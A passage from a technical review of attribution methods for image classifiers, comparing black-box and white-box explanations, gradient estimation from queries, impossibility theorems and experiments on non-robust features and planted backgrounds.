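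This matters especially for research on fragility. Petsiuk and colleagues write that in the deletion test "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", which is also the aim of an attacker. A map could score well by highlighting places where a few black pixels create misleading edges, even if those places contributed little to the original decision.

Results from Chockler and colleagues are consistent with this concern. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, GradientSHAP had the best deletion score, 0.098 against 0.340 for ReX, but ReX had the better insertion score, 1.110 against 0.647. (These scores are relative to the confidence on the full image, so they can exceed 1.) They conclude that deletion is a poor measure of quality, because an image can contain several sufficient sets. One of their photographs has four separate regions that are each enough for the label "starfish", so if a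 map shows all four, many pixels must be deleted before the confidence drops. GradientSHAP's low deletion score could also arise because blackening the scattered pixels that a gradient map ranks highest disturbs the network like noise. Their comparison does not distinguish between these two possible causes.

One reply to the objection is to delete the top-ranked pixels from every training image, train a new network on the results, and measure how much accuracy drops. Because the new network was trained on masked images, their strangeness no longer explains the drop. But it can learn from whatever evidence remains, so a small drop may mean that the images contain duplicate evidence, not that the map was wrong. Retraining also discards any flaw specific to the original weights, such as the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified. It takes a lot of computation and requires the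 training data.

Other researchers change the fill. Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image to avoid sharp artificial edges. They found that blurring does not work for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. A generative model can produce a more natural replacement, but it may also recreate the evidence that was removed. Kelly and Chockler allow a second photograph as the fill. They also define a stricter kind of explanation, which must preserve the label under several fills. This helps avoid dependence on one arbitrary colour but requires more queries.

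Chockler and colleagues placed black patches on ImageNet photographs and argue that the results are perfectly valid images, since real objects often block the view of others. The argument is convincing for one patch over part of a scene, but weaker for a test that ends with nearly the whole image masked.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on how to score explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups, and found no standard protocol. They warn against judging maps by eye, because a strange-looking map may come from a faulty explanation or a faulty network, and the viewer cannot tell which.

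Even with a better fill, the deletion test would not measure vulnerability to small perturbations. On the darker three-pixel image from the previous section, a map would score better by ranking the third pixel highest, although an attacker gains more by changing the first pixel.

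## What theory says queries can recover

Anyone who can query a classifier and read its scores can estimate its input gradient, so much of the difference between black-box and white-box explanation is the number of queries required. That number grows with the number of pixels. Most black-box explainers reduce it by treating groups of pixels as units, but this can completely hide a fragile feature, no matter how many queries the explainer makes.

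### Estimating a gradient from scores

The pixel-by-pixel method described earlier is called finite differences. For a small step σ, it estimates:

gᵢ = [ f(x + σeᵢ) − f(x) ] / σ

Here f is a class score, and eᵢ is 1 at the i-th input value and 0 everywhere else. An image with d values takes d + 1 queries. That is 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 268,204 for a 299-by-299 colour image, the size used by the standard ImageNet network Inception V3. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, mention a commercial image classifier that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, one gradient for the larger image would cost about $640.

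The step must be neither too large nor too small. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, prove that the length of the error vector is at most:

√d · Lσ/2 + 2√d · r/σ

L measures how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes, and r is the largest error in a reported score. A large step makes the estimate less accurate because the gradient changes along the way, while a small step magnifies errors in the scores. For example, if a company rounds its scores to two decimals, changing a pixel with a gradient of 0.05 by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.0005, which the rounding usually erases.

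A second estimator changes all the values at once. It draws a random Gaussian pattern u, queries the image with σu added and with σu subtracted, and averages over n such mirrored pairs:

g = (1/n) · Σ [ f(x + σu) − f(x − σu) ] / 2σ · u

How accurate this is can be worked out exactly for a linear model with weights w. Each pair then contributes (w·u)u, which equals w on average. Berahas and colleagues derive the identity needed for the spread around that average:

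E[ (w·u)² uuᵀ ] = |w|² I + 2wwᵀ

Subtracting wwᵀ gives the covariance of one pair's contribution, |w|² I + wwᵀ. Its diagonal entries add up to (d + 1)|w|², and averaging n independent pairs divides this by n. The expected squared error, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, is therefore:

E|g − w|² / |w|² = (d + 1)/n

With 5,000 queries, or 2,500 pairs, this relative squared error is about 0.3 for the 784 values of a 28-by-28 grey image. It is about 107 for the 268,203 values of an Inception V3 image, compared with 1 for an estimate of zero everywhere. The error vector for the Inception V3 image is therefore about ten times as long as the gradient.

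Sampling random directions is a poor way to get an accurate gradient. On the linear model with 784 inputs, finite differences recover the weights exactly with 785 queries if the scores contain no noise. Berahas and colleagues show that random sampling needs at least about as many samples as there are inputs to match finite differences, and conclude that random sampling offers no advantage for standard optimisation methods.

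An attacker can succeed with a much less accurate gradient estimate. Ilyas and colleagues used the mirrored-pair estimate in PGD to attack Inception V3 on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.05, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each image. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, less than a twentieth of the number finite differences need to estimate one gradient.

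The linear model shows how this is possible. If all 268,203 weights have the same size, an estimate from 2,500 pairs gets each sign right about 54% of the time. An attack that follows those signs achieves roughly 8% of the largest possible change in the score. That may be enough to fool the classifier, because the largest possible change adds up over 268,203 values. An attribution map drawn from the same estimate would be almost pure noise, because each entry's error is about ten times its true value. Explaining a model pixel by pixel can therefore take very many queries even when fooling it through queries is easy.

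Attacks need more queries when the classifier returns less information. With only the top label and its score, Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 93.6% of images, using a median of 49,624 queries. With the label alone, they approximated the score by adding random noise to each trial image and measuring how often the classifier returned the desired label. That attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images, using a median of 2.7 million queries.

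### GEEX, a gradient-like map from queries

Cai and Wunder turned gradient estimation into an explanation method, GEEX. Its estimator draws noisy copies z of the image from a distribution π centred on x, and weights each copy's score by the gradient of log π:

η(x) = (1/n) · Σ f(z) · ∇ₓ log π(z | x)

With Gaussian noise, ∇ₓ log π is (z − x)/σ². The method multiplies each noise pattern by the score it produced and averages the results, so patterns that raise the score dominate the average. GEEX also uses mirrored pairs to reduce sampling error.

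An estimated gradient inherits the weakness of a real one, which can be zero for a pixel that matters. Cai and Wunder therefore average along the path from a baseline b to the image, as Integrated Gradients does:

ξᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average of [ f(x(α) + noise) · noiseᵢ / σ² ], with x(α) = b + α(x − b)

GEEX draws a new position on the path, α between 0 and 1, for every noise pattern, whereas a simple implementation would pick a few points and query each many times. GEEX can therefore combine information from neighbouring points, and it doesn't need a rule for dividing the queries between them.

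Cai and Wunder prove that the attributions have five properties when the number of samples is large:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score.
- **Sensitivity:** if the image and the baseline differ in one value and get different scores, that value receives a non-zero attribution.
- **Insensitivity:** a value that the model ignores receives zero.
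- **Implementation invariance:** two models that always give the same outputs receive the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.

The completeness proof assumes that the estimate converges to the exact gradient. With noise of a fixed size, it converges instead to the gradient of a smoothed score, the average of f over the noisy copies. For example, if a model has one input and the score x³, the baseline is 0, the image is 1 and the noise has σ = 1, then the gradient of the smoothed score is 3x² + 3σ². Its average along the path is 4, but completeness requires 1, the amount the score rises. The sensitivity proof relies on completeness, so it has the same gap. Cai and Wunder used σ = 1.0 for small grey images and 0.3 for ImageNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, even 0.3 is about ten times the usual attack budget.

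The GEEX experiments used small convolutional networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), and Inception V3 for ImageNet. Every black-box method had 5,000 queries. Their version of the deletion test averages the proportional fall in the classifier's score as the top-ranked pixels are replaced, so higher is better. The replacement pixels were black for the greyscale images, and came from either a blurred copy of the image or random noise for ImageNet.

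| Map | Access | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet, blurred fill | ImageNet, noise fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 0.9434 | 0.9275 | 0.8805 | 0.9155 |
| GEEX | Scores | 0.9466 | 0.9350 | 0.7952 | 0.9058 |
| RISE | Scores | 0.9101 | 0.8931 | 0.7659 | 0.8699 |
| LIME | Scores | 0.8653 | 0.8167 | 0.6928 | 0.8837 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.8838 | 0.8399 | 0.3781 | 0.8557 |
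| Estimated gradient, no path | Scores | 0.8833 | 0.8379 | 0.3806 | 0.7289 |
| Random order | None | 0.3085 | 0.3567 | 0.4003 | 0.7434 |

GEEX matches Integrated Gradients on the small images and trails it on ImageNet, as one would expect, since the sampling error grows with d. Its ImageNet score moved closer to Integrated Gradients' score as Cai and Wunder allowed more queries. The ImageNet gap also depends on the fill. It is 0.085 with a blurred fill but only 0.010 with noise, which does so much damage that even deleting pixels in random order scores 0.7434.

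In most of these tests, a method's access to the model mattered less than what it measured. SmoothGrad, which uses real gradients, and the estimated gradient, which uses queries, score almost the same on the first three tests. On ImageNet with a blurred fill, both do much worse than the two path methods and slightly worse than random deletion. Deletion tests measure contribution rather than sensitivity, so this ranking is not evidence that the path methods would be better at finding what an attacker can change.

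For ImageNet, GEEX also needed mask smoothing, which blurs each noise pattern with a Gaussian filter 5 pixels wide with a standard deviation of 0.7. Neighbouring pixels then tend to change together, which makes a query more likely to disturb a whole edge or texture and makes the map less noisy. But blurring violates the estimator's assumption that the noise in each pixel is independent. Cai and Wunder describe this as a trade-off between the usefulness and the correctness of the explanation.

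### When LIME and SmoothGrad agree

Mirrored noise is close to what LIME would do if it added noise to pixels instead of hiding superpixels. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study such a variant, which they call C-LIME, for "continuous LIME". It draws noisy copies a of the input, queries the model on each, and fits a linear surrogate by ordinary least squares. They prove that with unlimited samples its coefficients are identical to SmoothGrad's average gradients:

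SmoothGradᵢ = C-LIMEᵢ = cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

The right-hand side is the covariance between the score and the i-th input value, divided by the variance of the noise. C-LIME gives this ratio because it fits a least-squares slope, which is a covariance divided by a variance. SmoothGrad averages derivatives, and by Stein's lemma the average derivative of a function under Gaussian noise equals the same ratio. For the score x³, both methods give 3x² + 3σ². The mirrored-pair estimator has the same limit, so all three converge to the same explanation for a given amount of noise.

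The theorem holds under conditions that ordinary image LIME does not meet:

- The inputs are continuous, and both methods draw their samples from the same Gaussian distribution around the input.
- The surrogate is linear, and every sample has equal weight, whereas LIME gives less weight to heavily masked images.
- The fit includes no penalty or limit on the number of non-zero coefficients.
- There are no superpixels, and nothing is switched off.
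- SmoothGrad averages the signed gradients, not the absolute values that many displayed maps use.

Even where SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in the limit, they need different numbers of samples. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues prove, the number of gradients SmoothGrad needs grows with log d, where d is the number of input values, while the number of queries C-LIME needs grows with d log d. Going from an MNIST image to an Inception V3 image multiplies d by 342 but less than doubles log d.

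The experiments were small, using two-layer networks trained on an artificial dataset with two features, on company bankruptcies with 15 and on online shopping sessions with 11. About 100 samples were enough for the two explanations to coincide, far fewer than the bounds require. None of the experiments used images, where d is thousands of times larger.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast either explanation can change as the input changes. The limit is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to σ. More noise therefore gives a steadier map, but the map describes the model's behaviour over a wider neighbourhood. Cutting σ from 0.3 to 0.03, close to the size of an attack, makes the limit ten times higher.

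### What LIME computes for images

In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analyse standard LIME, which uses superpixels. They assume that the score is bounded, the segmentation is fixed, and LIME hides each superpixel independently with probability one half. They also omit the mild penalty on large coefficients in LIME's default code, which has little effect when samples far outnumber superpixels. Under these conditions, the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of queries grows.

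The guarantee of how fast this happens is very weak. The required number of queries contains the factor e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, that factor is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. LIME uses 1,000 queries by default, so the theorem gives no assurance about a single ordinary run. Such runs did match the predicted coefficients well in the paper's tests on simple models.

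The limit is easiest to interpret when the kernel is very wide, so that all masked images have equal weight. A superpixel's coefficient is then the average score when it is visible minus the average score when it is hidden. For the cat photograph from the previous section, the coefficients computed from all eight possible maskings are 0.615 for the face, 0.145 for the body and 0.045 for the grass. These nearly equal the Shapley values.

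Garreau and Mardaoui study how LIME handles shapes using a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. With a black fill, LIME correctly gives a coefficient of 1 to a superpixel that contains the whole shape and 0 to all others. If the shape crosses p superpixels, each receives about 1/2^(p−1) under a wide kernel, because the detector responds only when all of them are visible. A shape across eight superpixels gives each a coefficient of less than 0.01. This makes it hard to find a feature that needs evidence from all over the image, because each region's coefficient may be too small to notice. The segmentation can also mislead readers about where the shape is, since a superpixel that contains one pixel of the shape gets as much credit as one that contains most of it.

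For a linear model, the result holds at any kernel width. If the model multiplies pixel u by the weight λᵤ, the coefficient of superpixel j is:

βⱼ = Σ over u in superpixel j of λᵤ · (xᵤ − fillᵤ)

LIME adds up the signed contributions inside each superpixel, so positive and negative ones cancel. The contributions also depend on what replaces a hidden superpixel. By default, LIME uses the superpixel's average colour, so each pixel contributes only through its difference from that average.

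Integrated Gradients computes the same contributions one pixel at a time, with the fill as its baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore tested whether real networks behave linearly enough for LIME to match the sum of Integrated Gradients over each superpixel. For 1,000 images per network, they compared each method's top five superpixels and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. Two random lists would score about 0.05.

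| Network | Data | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| Three deeper networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.81, 0.75 and 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share two or three superpixels out of five. This is much better than chance, but the overlap falls for deeper networks and larger images. The coefficients differed considerably even when the lists matched. On a model whose score changes only in jumps, such as a random forest, the connection disappears because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The formula for linear models is therefore a fair guide to LIME on small, smooth networks and a much rougher one on a network like Inception V3.

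### A fragile region that LIME scores as zero

Cancellation inside a superpixel can hide the pixels an attacker would use. Suppose that a linear classifier takes a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels and accepts it if the score is above zero. In half A of the image, all 512 pixels have the value 0.6 and the weight 0.01. In half B, all 512 have the value 0.5, and the weights alternate between +0.05 and −0.05. The classifier adds a constant of −2.5.

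Half A contributes 512 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 3.072. In half B, the 256 positive weights add 6.4 and the 256 negative ones subtract 6.4, for a total of 0. The score is therefore 3.072 + 0 − 2.5 = 0.572, and the classifier accepts the image.

| | Half A | Half B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score when the half is blacked out | 3.072 | 0 |
| LIME coefficient, black fill | 3.072 | 0 |
| Size of the gradient at each pixel | 0.01 | 0.05 |
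| Largest fall an attacker can cause at ε = 0.03 | 0.154 | 0.768 |

An explainer that treats each half as a unit attributes the decision entirely to A. Yet an attacker who changes only A cannot lower the score below 0.418, so the decision stands. An attacker can reverse the decision by changing only B: darkening its pixels with positive weights by 0.03 and brightening the others by the same amount lowers the score to −0.196.

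Trying several black-box explainers would not help, because occlusion, LIME with a black fill, Kernel SHAP and ReX all give B zero. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, since they all hide the same regions and get the same unchanged score. LIME does worse with its default fill, which replaces each half with its average colour. Each half is already uniform, so the image doesn't change and LIME gives both halves zero.

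Smaller superpixels do not necessarily help either. Any superpixel in B with equally many positive and negative weights still contributes nothing, even if it contains only two pixels. In a superpixel with three pixels, two weights cancel and one is left over, so the superpixel contributes as much as one pixel instead of three.

The explainer missed B because it grouped the pixels, and it could have found B without access to the model's internals. Brightening one pixel at a time by 0.01 changes the score by 0.0005 in B and 0.0001 in A, so 1,025 queries recover the full gradient and show that each pixel in B matters five times as much as each pixel in A. C-LIME would converge to the same weights. Even an explainer with full white-box access misses B if it sums signed Integrated Gradients within each half, because the positive and negative contributions cancel there too.

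Mask smoothing in GEEX is a milder form of grouping that can have a similar effect. Suppose the weights in B form a checkerboard. If neighbouring pixels change together, their opposite weights mostly cancel within each query, and the blurred noise pattern spreads what remains over pixels of both signs. With the filter that Cai and Wunder used for ImageNet, the estimated gradient keeps about a thousandth as much of a checkerboard as of a uniform pattern. B would therefore appear about 200 times fainter than A, even though its weights are five times as large. More queries would reduce the random error in this map but would not make B more visible.

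A map of regions can reveal B if it measures the sum of the absolute gradients, which is 5.12 in A and 25.6 in B. Multiplying these sums by ε gives the attacker's exact gains. Real networks are not linear, and their fragile patterns are unlikely to cancel so neatly. Experiments are needed to find out how often something similar happens in a trained network.

### Impossibility results

Scoring every pixel separately avoids cancellation within a group, but some methods can fail even then. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this for methods that are both complete and linear, in the senses given above for GEEX. For a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, a feature's attribution can be no better than a random guess for inferring how the model behaves, for example whether slightly increasing that feature would raise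 the score.

Two classifiers can respond differently to an attack even when their attributions are identical, so the attributions alone can't tell them apart. In a one-pixel example, the pixel's value is 0.6, the baseline is black, and both classifiers give a score of 0 at the baseline and 0.3 at the image. The first classifier's score rises in a straight line. The second's climbs to 0.5 at a pixel value of 0.55 and then falls steeply, passing 0.3 at 0.6. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.3 in both cases. But if an attacker brightens the pixel by 0.03, the first score rises by 0.015 and the second falls by 0.12.

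The same thing can happen in an image with many pixels. If the score is a sum of separate terms, one per pixel, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give each pixel the change in its term between the baseline and the image. The attribution does not depend on the term's shape near the image.

The result covers both white-box and black-box methods because it depends on completeness and linearity, not on how a method computes its attributions. Kernel SHAP, which uses only queries, and Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients, are both complete and linear. The result also applies to GEEX to the extent that GEEX has the properties claimed for it. More samples or more access to the model would make the attributions more precise but would not distinguish the two one-pixel classifiers.

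The theorem does not cover the plain input gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient is +0.5 for one classifier and −4 for the other, and two queries close to the image are enough to estimate it. But it describes only very small changes, and could be wrong about a change of 0.03 if the network's slope changes within that distance. LIME is not complete either. Its wide-kernel coefficients for the cat photograph add up to 0.805, while the difference in scores is 0.82. LIME still cannot tell the two one-pixel classifiers apart, because it only switches regions on and off. With a black fill, it queries both classifiers only at 0 and 0.6 and gives both a coefficient of 0.3.

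These worst-case results show that misleading models exist within the class, not that a network trained on photographs is usually one of them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises them on other grounds, arguing that simple attributions can be expected to fail on highly non-linear functions. Its own impossibility result shows that attributions to individual features fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features, which the network learns during training.

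Whether grouping helps depends on which pixels go together. Grouping caused the problem in the two-halves example, but grouping the pixels of half B by the sign of their weights gives one group that contributes +6.4 and another that contributes −6.4, so both would stand out on a map. A segmentation algorithm that uses only colours and edges has no way to find those groups. A network that learns its own groups might find them, but using this approach to explain an existing model requires training a new model.

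*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if some features are collinear, meaning that they carry the same information, no ranking of features can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that the scores add up. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in the training data. One network may rely on the first and an equally accurate network on the second, so a ranking that puts the pixels in the same order for both networks must be wrong about one of them. Leaving the two pixels unranked avoids the error but makes the ranking incomplete. The proof assistant Lean has checked the core proof. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly identical, so a map may change after retraining even if the model has become no more or less robust. The theorem still allows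 a method to describe one fixed network correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then testing that directly with repeated queries. They find that once the question is precise, this simple approach can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

A precise question can take few queries to answer. In the two-halves example, an auditor could find out which half is more sensitive to small changes by adding 0.03 or −0.03 at random to every pixel in one half, querying the model, and repeating this 100 times for each half. The scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.034 for B and 0.007 for A, so 200 queries would identify B as the fragile half. For a linear model, multiplying each figure by the square root of 512 gives an upper bound on how far an attacker could move the score with changes of that size to that half,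 about 0.77 for B and 0.15 for A. A deep network can be nonlinear in ways that random noise does not reveal, so the bound may not hold. The auditor would then have to run a query-based attack confined to each half, which would take closer to the thousands of queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed.

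## Experiments in which the responsible feature is known

Researchers can check whether an explanation finds the feature a classifier relies on only if they know that feature beforehand. They can plant one in the training images, such as a background that always accompanies one class, or they can build images in which only fragile features predict the label. Explanation methods usually find large, visible planted features, and black-box methods find them about as well as most white-box ones. The methods do worse on faint or unexpected features, which are closer to what an attacker exploits.

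### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested their theory of non-robust features by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training set. For the "robust" version, they began with an adversarially trained network and treated the activations in its last layer before the class scores as the features it uses. For each training image x, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps to bring its activations close to those of x:

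min over x′ of ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

Here g gives the activations, and ‖·‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The new image x′ received the label of x. Since the starting image was unrelated to that label, only features that the robust network uses should still predict it. A second set, built from the features of an ordinarily trained network, served as a control.

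They then trained new networks on both sets without any attacks and tested them on normal test images. In the table below, ε limits the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation. A perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, changes each value by about 0.009, or 2.3 levels out of 255.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
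| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control set, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set produced a network that was fairly resistant to adversarial attack, though much less so than an adversarially trained one. The training images can therefore make a network more or less fragile, even if the training method stays the same.

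A second experiment isolated the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for every training image, used PGD with ε = 0.5 to make an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks entirely mislabelled, because the perturbations are almost invisible. They built one version in which the wrong class was random, and another in which it depended on the true class, so that every cat became a "deer", for example. Networks trained on these images did surprisingly well on normal, correctly labelled test images:

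| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts ImageNet's animal photographs into nine broad classes, so guessing would score about 11%, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-label result is more striking because a network that had learned the visible shape of a cat from that training set would call every cat in the test set a deer, so the actual network could only have learned the correct labels from the perturbations.

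### Disputes over the result

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the attack had also added traces of robust features to the images. He trained a linear classifier using only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-label images, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so some of the accuracy in that version comes from robust features. After training on the fixed-label images, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-label experiment is therefore better evidence that a network can learn to classify from fragile features alone.

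Some adversarial examples contain no such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the attack so that it fooled one network, f, but left ten similar networks f₁ to f₁₀ unaffected. The attack looks for a perturbed image x′ that minimises:

L(f, x′, wrong class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, true class)

With each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, these images fooled the original network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time. Images made with ordinary PGD fooled the two networks 99.6% and 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment. A network trained on his images classified 2.5% of normal test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on PGD images. Nakkiran's perturbations, like the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues later found among ordinary attacks, exploit flaws in a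 single network.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile feature in the data. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. But a deep network that had memorised the wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network had been robust after its first pass through the training data, so the fragility came from overfitting.

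In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers accept that adversarial examples can come from such flaws, but claim that useful non-robust features also exist, so fixing the flaws would not be enough. They add that Nakkiran's result supports their earlier finding that, across five network designs, attacks on the original network more often fooled the designs that learned better from the fixed-label images. Attacks that do not transfer should therefore teach a new network little, as Nakkiran found.

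Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They built robust and non-robust training sets by the first method described above and used them for both labelled training and self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to represent images without labels. They measured accuracy as a share of what the same training method achieves on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, training on non-robust images gave 64.5% of the original accuracy with labels but only 7.4% with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image. Robust images gave 88.0% and 77.5% respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This limits their value as general knowledge about images, but an explanation of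 an ordinary classifier still has to account for them, because that classifier was trained with labels.

Li and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks used by RobustBench, against networks trained on robust images. Accuracy was 18.93% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. Under a per-pixel budget of 4/255, it was 12.37% in one test. That budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 0.87, so part of the drop comes from allowing larger perturbations.

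Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a newer explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They argue that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features then overlap slightly, so activating one also activates others. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 activates the target by 0.5. An attacker can therefore activate a "cat" feature by slightly activating many features unrelated to cats. In this account, a network can learn from mislabelled images because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful for classification.

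Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using toy networks that represent 100 known features with only 20 units. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by training sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the network's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on robust networks. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so the evidence that it causes fragility comes from the toy networks.

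*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) moves this kind of test closer to real image classifiers. It adds a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and other image sets. The layer's width controls how much the features overlap, and their directions are known, so researchers can compare an actual attack with the best attack that the overlaps allow in theory. Checking an explanation against these directions requires access to activations, because the directions lie inside the network.

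### Features without a location

A fragile feature, like the faint checkerboard described earlier, may have no single location for an attribution map to highlight. In the fixed-label experiment, the evidence for the correct class consists of tiny changes that can extend over the whole picture, so a map that highlights the animal could miss it. If the attack exploits overlapping features, the pixels it changes may not belong to anything related to the class they trigger. The images in Nakkiran's black-and-white task contain no fragile feature to highlight.

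Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They cite SmoothGrad as one of several methods that make explanations easier to read but, in their view, hide features the network uses. Their experiments show that a fragile feature need not be recognisable. They did not test any attribution method or measure how far the perturbations spread, so they do not show how often a fragile feature is confined to a small region.

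### Maps of randomised networks

A more basic test is whether a map depends on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and observed how the maps changed. A map that stays the same after all the learned weights are replaced cannot be explaining what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

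All the methods tested were white-box. Input-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a classifier.

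When several layers had random weights, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions had changed so much that their ranking no longer matched the original. The change in signs matters for fragility because attacks such as FGSM depend on the gradient's signs.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort these tests. It uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each network needs only one of the objects, so the correct answer is known. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version. But the objects are large and visible, so passing is weak evidence that a method can find a faint pattern spread over the image.

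The 2018 tests do not cover black-box explainers. These explainers compute their maps from the network's outputs, so the maps must depend more on what the network has learned than those of guided backpropagation seem to. But a LIME map takes the outlines of its superpixels from the image, so it could also look plausible for a network with random weights.

### A planted background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, compared black-box and white-box methods on the same planted feature. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified pictures of skies and bamboo forests with 97% accuracy even when they contained no animal, so it had learned the background.

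One experiment compared the outputs of 15 attribution methods with two masks. Similarity was measured with an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for random ones. The first mask gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The second weights the background by a map of the same background without the animal. The table shows scores for seven of the methods, averaged over 190 images.

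| Method | Access | Similarity to the plain mask | Similarity to the weighted mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Class scores | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | Class scores | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Input gradient | Gradients | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients and activations | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | Gradients | 0.075 | 0.98 |

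On the plain mask, the black-box methods LIME and Kernel SHAP score slightly below the input gradient and clearly below Integrated Gradients. Access to the network's internals gives at most a modest advantage here, and some white-box methods do worse than both LIME and Kernel SHAP.

The weighted mask is a weaker test because it depends on an attribution map. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, scores best on the weighted mask but among the worst on the plain mask. A method can apparently score well by highlighting the same parts of the background each time, even if its map looks nothing like the background as a whole.

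Even the plain mask is an imperfect ground truth. The 97% accuracy shows that the background is enough for the network to classify the images, but the network may also use the animal. A faithful map would then assign the animal some importance and score lower for it. The planted feature is also easier to find than a fragile one, because it covers a large region that superpixels can isolate and, like the grass behind the fish, is spurious but robust.

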